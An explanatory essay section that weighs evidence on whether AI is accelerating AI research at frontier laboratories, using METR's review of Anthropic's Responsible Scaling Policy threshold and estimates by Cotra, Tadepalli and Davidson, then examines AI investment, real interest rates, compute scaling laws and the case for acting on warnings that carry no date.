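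### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

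In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

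METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

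The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule with a sharp threshold needs a more precise measurement than anyone has. Anthropic would do better to say in advance what it will do if the estimate is close to 2 and the interval includes 2.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out by how much. She starts with two sources of capability:

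effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Researchers raise it by finding better training methods and model designs. Gains in efficiency multiply gains in compute, so their exponential growth rates add.

If training compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Training compute still contributes only one, so efficiency has to contribute three, three times its old rate. If efficiency already provided two thirds of the growth, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

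Next she asks what produces efficiency gains. Researchers need time to think of ideas and write code, and they need compute to test the results. In a simple version of the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, the two inputs matter equally:

rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of roughly 4 to 9.

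Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work. Growth in staff and compute used to offset this, but only at the old pace. The uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace, so Cotra estimates that it is perhaps tenfold after several months of acceleration, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to researchers working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

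The result depends heavily on the speed-up she starts from. The table applies her first two steps to METR's range of figures, assuming that efficiency used to supply half to two thirds of progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up. It does not account for diminishing returns.

| Overall speed-up | Required speed-up in efficiency gains | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
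| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

A speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, would therefore need only about a threefold uplift. The estimate also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would become about 2.7 to 4.8, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would become about 10 to 39.

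Cotra notes that her answer of about 10 fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at about 12. That agreement would strongly support her answer if the staff reports were reliable.

### Experimental compute and the staff polls

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later grew less comfortable doing so. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first objects to the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training models, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic increased its compute for experiments, because a company gains more from giving researchers more experiments to run when they become more productive.

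He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to trend, with no change in AI uplift, speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. In Cotra's simpler formula, doubling experimental compute multiplies the rate of efficiency gains by √2, or about 1.41, which speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.21 to 1.28.

This is a serious gap in the case for crediting AI, but Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what Anthropic ought to have done, without figures for what it did. His explanation also gives AI an indirect role, since the company adds compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. The distinction matters for the future because a company can move compute from other uses into experiments only until it runs out of compute to move, while uplift from AI can keep growing as the models improve.

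Tadepalli also criticizes the figure of 12, which comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also given little weight to a more formal company survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

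Tadepalli suspects that people remember their best days when they estimate how much AI speeds them up. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up, but he wouldn't claim that for all his work. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers. People who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

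He then calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute than lose its frontier models. The 98% figure is consistent with a rule that making everyone *n* times faster is worth as much as having *n*² times as many people, since extra people partly duplicate each other's work. Under that rule, a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the staff, so one researcher in 49, about 2%, could use AI to match what the full staff produced without it.

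Tadepalli finds this absurd and doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with it. Cotra accepts something close to it, writing that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. They disagree about whether the implication is a surprising fact about AI or a sign that the uplift figure is wrong.

OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade for its *Research acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. He calculates that both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The same rule gives his headcount result. If 60% of the staff with the newer AI can match the full staff without it, each person works √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, times as fast. For speed-ups of this size, Greenblatt's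 model gives an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

This survey's question is better than those in the emoji polls because respondents had to name something they would give up. But the 1.3 figure covers only the gain from newer models, not the full benefit of AI, because the alternative was GPT-5.2, which was already useful for research. The respondents work at OpenAI, and Anthropic's internal models may help more. The respondents' answers are also guesses, since few researchers have run a team with 40% fewer people.

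An estimate from earlier in 2026 falls between the extremes. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year and about 1.6 a few months later. The estimate covers only engineering, and Anthropic has had stronger models since.

Cotra's formula can combine Tadepalli's two explanations. If experimental compute were twice its trend level and the labour uplift were 1.3, overall progress would be about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That would account for METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, but not its figure of 1.9 for Anthropic alone. To reach 1.9, Anthropic would need a larger labour uplift, much more experimental compute, or both.

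### Google DeepMind's conflicting signals

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A speed-up would be expected there if AI assistance now determined how fast laboratories advance. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

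A month later, in November 2026, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had instead called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have meant any use of AI to build its successors, which can help a great deal without making overall progress accelerate. AI's contribution may also have grown since the data for the October finding were collected. That finding still deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because it came from a measured index.

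Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind's recent models, which he thinks have largely closed the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models. If better internal models were the key to faster progress, he argues, a laboratory with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap between the companies' unreleased models probably remains. Google DeepMind could also have caught up by using more compute, as its own account of Argon suggests, while AI sped up research at all three companies. Its recovery is therefore evidence that AI uplift does not outweigh all other factors, but only weak evidence that the uplift is small.

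### Where the feedback loop is strong and where it may break

A one-off doubling of the pace would be important, but an intelligence explosion requires progress that keeps accelerating. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers what METR's findings add to the case. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks whether the loop could accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute:

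better AI → more research labour → more total research effort → better AI

The strengths of the stages multiply, so a weak stage can cancel out a strong one. If the first stage were twice as strong as expected and the second stage were only half as strong, the loop would be no stronger than expected.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much research labour better AI adds. Anthropic's index rose by about as much as it would have in two years at the earlier pace, and according to METR that was enough to greatly increase the effective research workforce. Davidson would have expected this to take a much larger rise. Tadepalli's criticism also applies most to this step, because if the true uplift is closer to 1.3 than 10, the same rise in capability produced far less labour than Davidson supposes.

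Davidson changes his view only slightly on the step from labour to total effort, where experimental compute could become the bottleneck. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless training compute also grows faster. The doubling does not test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, and researchers could not discover or benefit from those without bigger training runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

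In the last step of the loop, total research effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for this step is a little stronger than before, because some recent gains seem to have come more easily than expected. He points out that if AI did not supply much extra labour, something else must explain the faster progress. Either research effort yields more than people thought, which would also strengthen the loop, or inputs such as hiring and experimental compute grew unusually fast. Tadepalli's explanation avoids strengthening the loop only if those inputs did grow that fast.

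Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable". He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the loop did not accelerate. METR's assessment does not address whether automated research would produce superintelligence.

### What outsiders can conclude

METR's published report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says they also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic said the aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible commercial and safety reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the 80% estimate.

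They have to treat that estimate as informed testimony. Several facts support METR's credibility. It took no money from Anthropic, published its criticism of the redactions, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its finding does not seem to simply confirm what the team already believed. However, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

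The full evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the full evidence answers Tadepalli's objection about experimental compute.

The public evidence supports some claims much better than others. Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster on benchmarks since October 2025, because every variation of the analysis that METR reports gives a figure above 1. AI probably contributed, given how much of the work it now does. The claims that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that nothing obvious will slow it in the next year, depend far more on METR's word. Outsiders have no way to look for mistakes, so even those who trust METR's judgement should be less confident in these two claims than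 METR is.

The argument from trend does not depend on the stronger claims of speedup. Even with a 1.3-fold speedup, the low end of METR's range, a milestone four years away at the old pace would arrive almost a year sooner. But a threefold speedup would leave only 16 months of warning instead of about three years, and outsiders cannot narrow that range without more data. Anthropic could help by publishing how its experimental compute has grown, even if only as a ratio to the earlier trend. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

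## What does the money invested in AI show?

Even if AI now speeds up AI research, laboratories still need money for chips, electricity and staff. This spending could be a reason for alarm because it causes progress, because it shows what people with a lot to lose expect from AI, or because companies and governments that have spent heavily find it hard to stop. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

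### How fast the money has grown

According to *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, private investment in AI was more than 20 times higher in 2025 than in 2012, while the number of research teams grew sixfold. Investment per team therefore more than tripled. Total investment grew by about 26% a year and the number of teams by about 15%.

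The largest technology firms are increasing their spending much faster than that. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would raise their combined capital spending by 77% that year, from about $410 billion to $725 billion. Fortune's figures from October 2026 add up to slightly more: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

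The laboratories' revenue is smaller but growing faster. In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

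Much of the rise from 3.2 to 8 comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would have grown faster even if both companies had kept their usual pace. Anthropic also sped up, tripling its revenue in the first three months of 2026, but Todd thought it could not sustain this because there was not enough compute for sale. In an October 2026 article, he put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

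### What do the investors expect?

Investors could reasonably spend $725 billion on AI if they expected it to produce very good software but not to transform the world. As a rough calculation, suppose the money buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment then has to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs. If the firms invested the same amount every year, they would eventually need about $950 billion a year. That would make AI one of the most profitable industries in history, but it is only about 0.8% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

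*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology firms' capital spending implies that investors expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. The model also relies on the industry's own forecasts, which a sceptic would question.

In a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars and their careers on another Industrial Revolution coming soon. He finds it entirely plausible that AI companies will instead make a lot of money in something like the boom of the late 1990s, without the economy growing at anything like the rates those people imagine. Capital spending would look much the same in either case, so to tell them apart, Halperin looks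 at a price that depends on how much wealth people expect to have.

### The test from real interest rates

The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. If a bond pays 3% and investors expect inflation of 2%, its real yield is about 1%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real rates should rise sharply if people come to expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract the savings that remain. Economists write the simplest version as the Ramsey rule:

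r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (the extra return people want for waiting at all), δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The parameter θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as growth of more than 30% a year, which would push the rate above 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 10% chance of extinction every year, the rate would be 13%. The test therefore works whether people expect rapid growth or fear extinction. Share prices are a poorer gauge because fear of extinction would lower them, while hope of rapid growth might raise them. Even rapid growth could lower them, since a higher interest rate makes distant profits worth less today.

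As evidence, Chow and colleagues compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with the growth that followed over 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth, and data from 89 countries on forecasters' inflation expectations gave similar results. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the observations overlap heavily. None of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so the test assumes that a relationship seen at ordinary growth rates also holds at much higher ones.

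The argument first appeared in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The paper suggested this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that investors were badly underestimating it.

### What rates have done since

Real rates have risen a good deal. Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years. By August it was around 3%, as Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

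The 30-year Treasury yield, not adjusted for inflation, rose from 4.63% on 27 February to 5.66% on 5 October, then fell to 5.30% by 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Inflation fears do not seem to explain most of this year's rise, because the economist Menzie Chinn found in *Is It Real?* (2026) that the increase in the 10-year yield since February had come mostly from the real yield, which excludes expected inflation.

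Some analysts link these numbers to AI. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested in August that the bond market "might be sniffing out" better productivity, Yasmin reported for Reuters. In October, strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expectations of faster productivity growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

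The product of those shares is 14%, which amounts to 0.14 points of the rise of about one percentage point between February and October. With θ at 1, the Ramsey rule translates this into expected growth that is 0.14 points a year higher. That is a respectable effect for a new technology, but transformative AI, as Chow and colleagues define it, would add nearly 30 points. Real yields are also still below the 4% that the 10-year bond reached in the dot-com years, when nobody was forecasting 30% growth.

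Yields can also rise for reasons unrelated to what people expect from AI. Robertson reports that large technology firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Lenders can ask for higher interest rates when so many borrowers compete for their money. ING estimates that AI companies' borrowing accounts for about a quarter of AI's effect on yields.

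### What the test can rule out

Halperin calls the test a "gut check" on extreme scenarios. He says it could not easily detect an expected rise in growth from 2% or 3% to 5%. It also has trouble detecting a modest probability of an extreme scenario, which matters more here because the argument from trend requires only a modest probability.

Andrews and Farboodi's version of the theory explains why. A bond's payment would be worth nothing to investors if humanity were extinct, or if everyone already had all they could want. If investors see a 20% chance of such an outcome before the bond matures, they will pay 20% less for it. Spread over 30 years, a 20% discount adds very little to the yearly return. The table shows roughly how many percentage points different probabilities would add to real yields.

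| Chance of such an outcome before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 2.3 |

With the 10-year real yield at 2.9%, investors as a group do not see an even chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 2036. Irving's estimate of a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, with the outcome settled within two to ten years, is hard to reconcile with bond prices. But a 10% chance would raise yields by only about one percentage point, and deficits or central-bank policy can move them that much. The low rates that critics cite are therefore good evidence against confident short timelines but only weak evidence against a one-in-ten risk.

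### Replies to the test

The test assumes that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, which some economists dispute. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model lets households differ in what they own. In the model, when AI automates most labour, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they save more.

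Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) gives another reply, which begins with the point that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would soon be worth little to a rich person, but if it also brings new goods, such as drugs that add decades of healthy life, people may want to have as much money as possible when those goods appear. Some critics also doubt that people who feared extinction would run down their savings, since they would still need the money if they were wrong.

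Researchers have tried to settle the direction by looking at how yields change when AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for general AI. Good news about AI progress thus coincided with lower rates, whereas Chow and colleagues' test predicts higher ones.

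Andrews and Farboodi take this as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously, because the releases moved prices in a market with no direct connection to AI. It is less clear what those investors believe. Under the standard theory, the fall in yields implies that the average release made them expect slightly slower growth, by about 0.05 points a year, or a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But Maresca's mechanism could produce the same fall with rising growth, and so could a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

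Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used a similar method to ask why real rates had risen since 2020. They studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. In the three-day windows around AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve for none, so they call the increase a puzzle. They drew on Andrews and Farboodi for the AI dates, so their result is not an independent confirmation. Their data end in 2025 and so do not cover this year's rise.

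This year's higher yields give little support to either side of the debate over AI. Most of the rise has other explanations, and model releases pushed yields down, so the rise is not proof that investors have come to expect transformative AI. Sceptics can still argue that investors do not behave as though growth of 30% were close. How much weight that argument deserves depends on whether Chow and colleagues or Maresca have the better model, and the data so far do not show which is better.

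Todd suggests watching the cost of renting compute, a price closer to the technology. If an AI could do a remote worker's job, companies should be willing to rent the chips that run it for roughly a worker's wage, which he puts at about $50 an hour. In spring 2026 a leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, rented for about $2 an hour. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. The increase is a sign of strong demand, but the price is still far below $50.

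### Does the spending make AI harder to stop?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than their businesses bring in.

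Governments are also backing investment in AI. CFG lists Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, which the Trump administration supports. China has a state plan worth about $138 billion, and the European Union has announced €200 billion in investment, most of it private.

Commitments like these change incentives. Once a company has built a data centre, it has already spent most of the money, so it will keep running the machines as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. A company that owes 30 years of rent has a strong reason to lobby against any rule that would leave its data centres empty. Its lenders, its suppliers and the towns that tax it may join in. A government that has promised voters an AI industry will also be embarrassed to ask that industry to pause.

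This is a serious obstacle to a pause, but a smaller one than the $3 trillion suggests, because most of the money is tied to computing capacity in general. The same chips that train a more dangerous model can also serve customers with an existing one. A rule that banned only training above some level of capability would cost the owners part of their expected profit, but most of their buildings would stay in use. The companies with the most to lose would be those whose value depends on having the next model, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

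Heavy borrowing also makes the boom easier to interrupt. Robertson reports that Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights told clients he expects real yields to keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them". A company that depends on lenders has to slow down when they lose confidence, whatever its managers believe about AI. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 showed that such confidence can weaken quickly. The commitments therefore make it harder for firms to choose to stop, but also leave them at risk of having to stop unexpectedly.

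### Why more compute makes better models

The strongest link between money and alarm is the most direct one, which runs through compute. Researchers describe how performance depends on compute with scaling laws. A developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and the model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Over a wide range, loss falls with training compute along a power law:

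L = L₀ + kC^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate k and α from smaller training runs. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the removable loss to 79% of its previous value (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79).

Every such step therefore costs ten times as much as the one before. To improve its models at a steady pace, a developer has to increase compute exponentially, so the trend in capability depends heavily on the trend in spending. The law also makes large investments less risky, since developers can estimate the loss of a huge model from a series of small ones before they pay for it. But the law is a pattern in past data that may not continue, and it predicts loss, which is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do.

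Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to something easier to interpret. They propose that METR's time horizon follows a power law too:

Y = K(AC)^γ

Y is the time horizon, K is a constant, C is training compute again, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is the effective compute that Cotra used in her calculation. If γ is 0.5, quadrupling effective compute doubles the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. They also found that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as time horizons between 2018 and 2025. If horizons double every seven months, that rate is about 3.3-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow nearly 12-fold a year, and the time horizon would grow by the square root of that, about 3.4-fold, which matches METR's original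 trend.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points accounted for about 91% of the variation, and for 95% after correcting for the less efficient training of the larger models. They do not consider the test decisive, because the line flattened slightly at the top and two families are a small sample.

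### How long can spending keep growing?

The four companies' capital spending can't keep growing by 75% a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $410 billion in 2025 to about $2.2 trillion in 2028 and $6.7 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is between 5% and 6% of today's world output. By 2035 spending would be about $110 trillion, nearly everything the world now produces in a year.

Revenue could pay for some of this growth. If the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 tripled every year, which is about OpenAI's past pace, it would reach $8.1 trillion by July 2030. But customers would pay that much only if AI were doing a large share of the world's work, which would mean it was transforming the economy or close to it. So within about five years, either AI becomes important enough for its revenue to fund spending on that scale, or spending growth slows sharply.

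Growth could slow without a collapse. The firms could keep spending a trillion dollars a year indefinitely and still add to the world's compute, because the price of compute keeps falling. If it went back to falling by 30% a year, a constant budget would buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, doubling every 23 months.

### What a slowdown would do to progress

It might seem that progress would lose only the part that comes from extra compute, while better algorithms kept arriving at the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithms would slow down as well, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model:

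growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If compute for experiments grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast too. Since growth in training compute has also slowed by half, time horizons grow at half their old rate.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AIs that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. For AIs that succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would come after spending growth slows.

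METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, requires roughly three and a half more doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take a little over a year. If spending stopped growing now and horizons doubled every 23 months along with compute, it would take more than six years.

Events since 2025 have weakened the model. Time horizons are already well ahead of the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. METR also found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which should not happen if compute alone sets the pace. Whitfill and colleagues could answer that their model also counts compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli suspects Anthropic has increased.

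They also state that the model leaves out research labour, and so excludes by assumption an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. In an appendix they add human researchers, which makes progress depend on the growth of labour as well as compute. If AI supplies that labour, it could make up for some of the lost compute. In their original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's staff expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to partly compensate. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, a range the best models have now roughly reached.

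### A window of high risk

Some people infer from the limit on spending that the next few years are unusually dangerous. Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI would take, but developers move through the range of possible amounts faster while spending booms. With spending rising 75% a year and compute prices falling 30%, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and increases a hundredfold in about five years. If spending then stays flat while prices keep falling at the same rate, the next hundredfold increase takes about 13 years. If the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere in either range, the chance of reaching it in a given year is more than twice as high during the boom.

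Forecasts by the AI Futures Project partly fit this pattern. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each estimated when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. Their dates imply a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. The table gives the average rate from August 2026 to each forecaster's median date, and from that date to the one by which he is 90% sure the Automated Coder will exist.

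| Forecaster | Median date | 90% date | Hazard rate before the median | Hazard rate after the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | April 2030 | 43% | 49% |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | January 2030 | October 2070 | 18% | 4% |

In Lifland's and Halstead's forecasts, the yearly chance of an Automated Coder falls by a factor of three to five after the median date. A limit on compute would produce that drop, but so would ordinary doubt about the method, since reaching 2030 without an Automated Coder would be a reason to think the task is harder than it looked. Kokotajlo's forecast has no such drop, because he is nearly certain that AI will automate coding before a slowdown in spending could matter much.

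It is also uncertain when the window will close. It would close early if lenders withdrew in 2027, and it might not close at all if AI took over enough of the research to sustain progress on a flat budget. Even at Lifland's 4% a year, the chance over a decade is about one in three.

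## Why be alarmed without knowing the date?

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by about 40 years on the date by which they are 90% sure AI will be able to automate coding. People who argue from the trend don't expect forecasters to settle such disagreements in time to be useful. They want action anyway, because protection takes years to build and they doubt anyone will get a clear signal of when to start.

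In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard worked out how to do it the next day, according to the NZ Herald. Szilard was the first to predict a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that his warning could not have included when the first bomb would be ready to test, which turned out to be six years later, however valuable that would have been.

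The comparison shows that a warning can be right, and worth acting on, without a date. It isn't evidence that the warning about AI is right, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose a warning that came true. Szilard also had firmer grounds, because by 1939 physicists knew that uranium atoms could split and could calculate how much energy each split released. Nobody can calculate what an AI will be able to do with a given amount of compute. Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, urged the government to speed up American research, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop work on AI.

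The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers a different complaint, that superhuman AI is too far away to worry about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. He argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it, because the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts another comparison, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic out-of-office reply.

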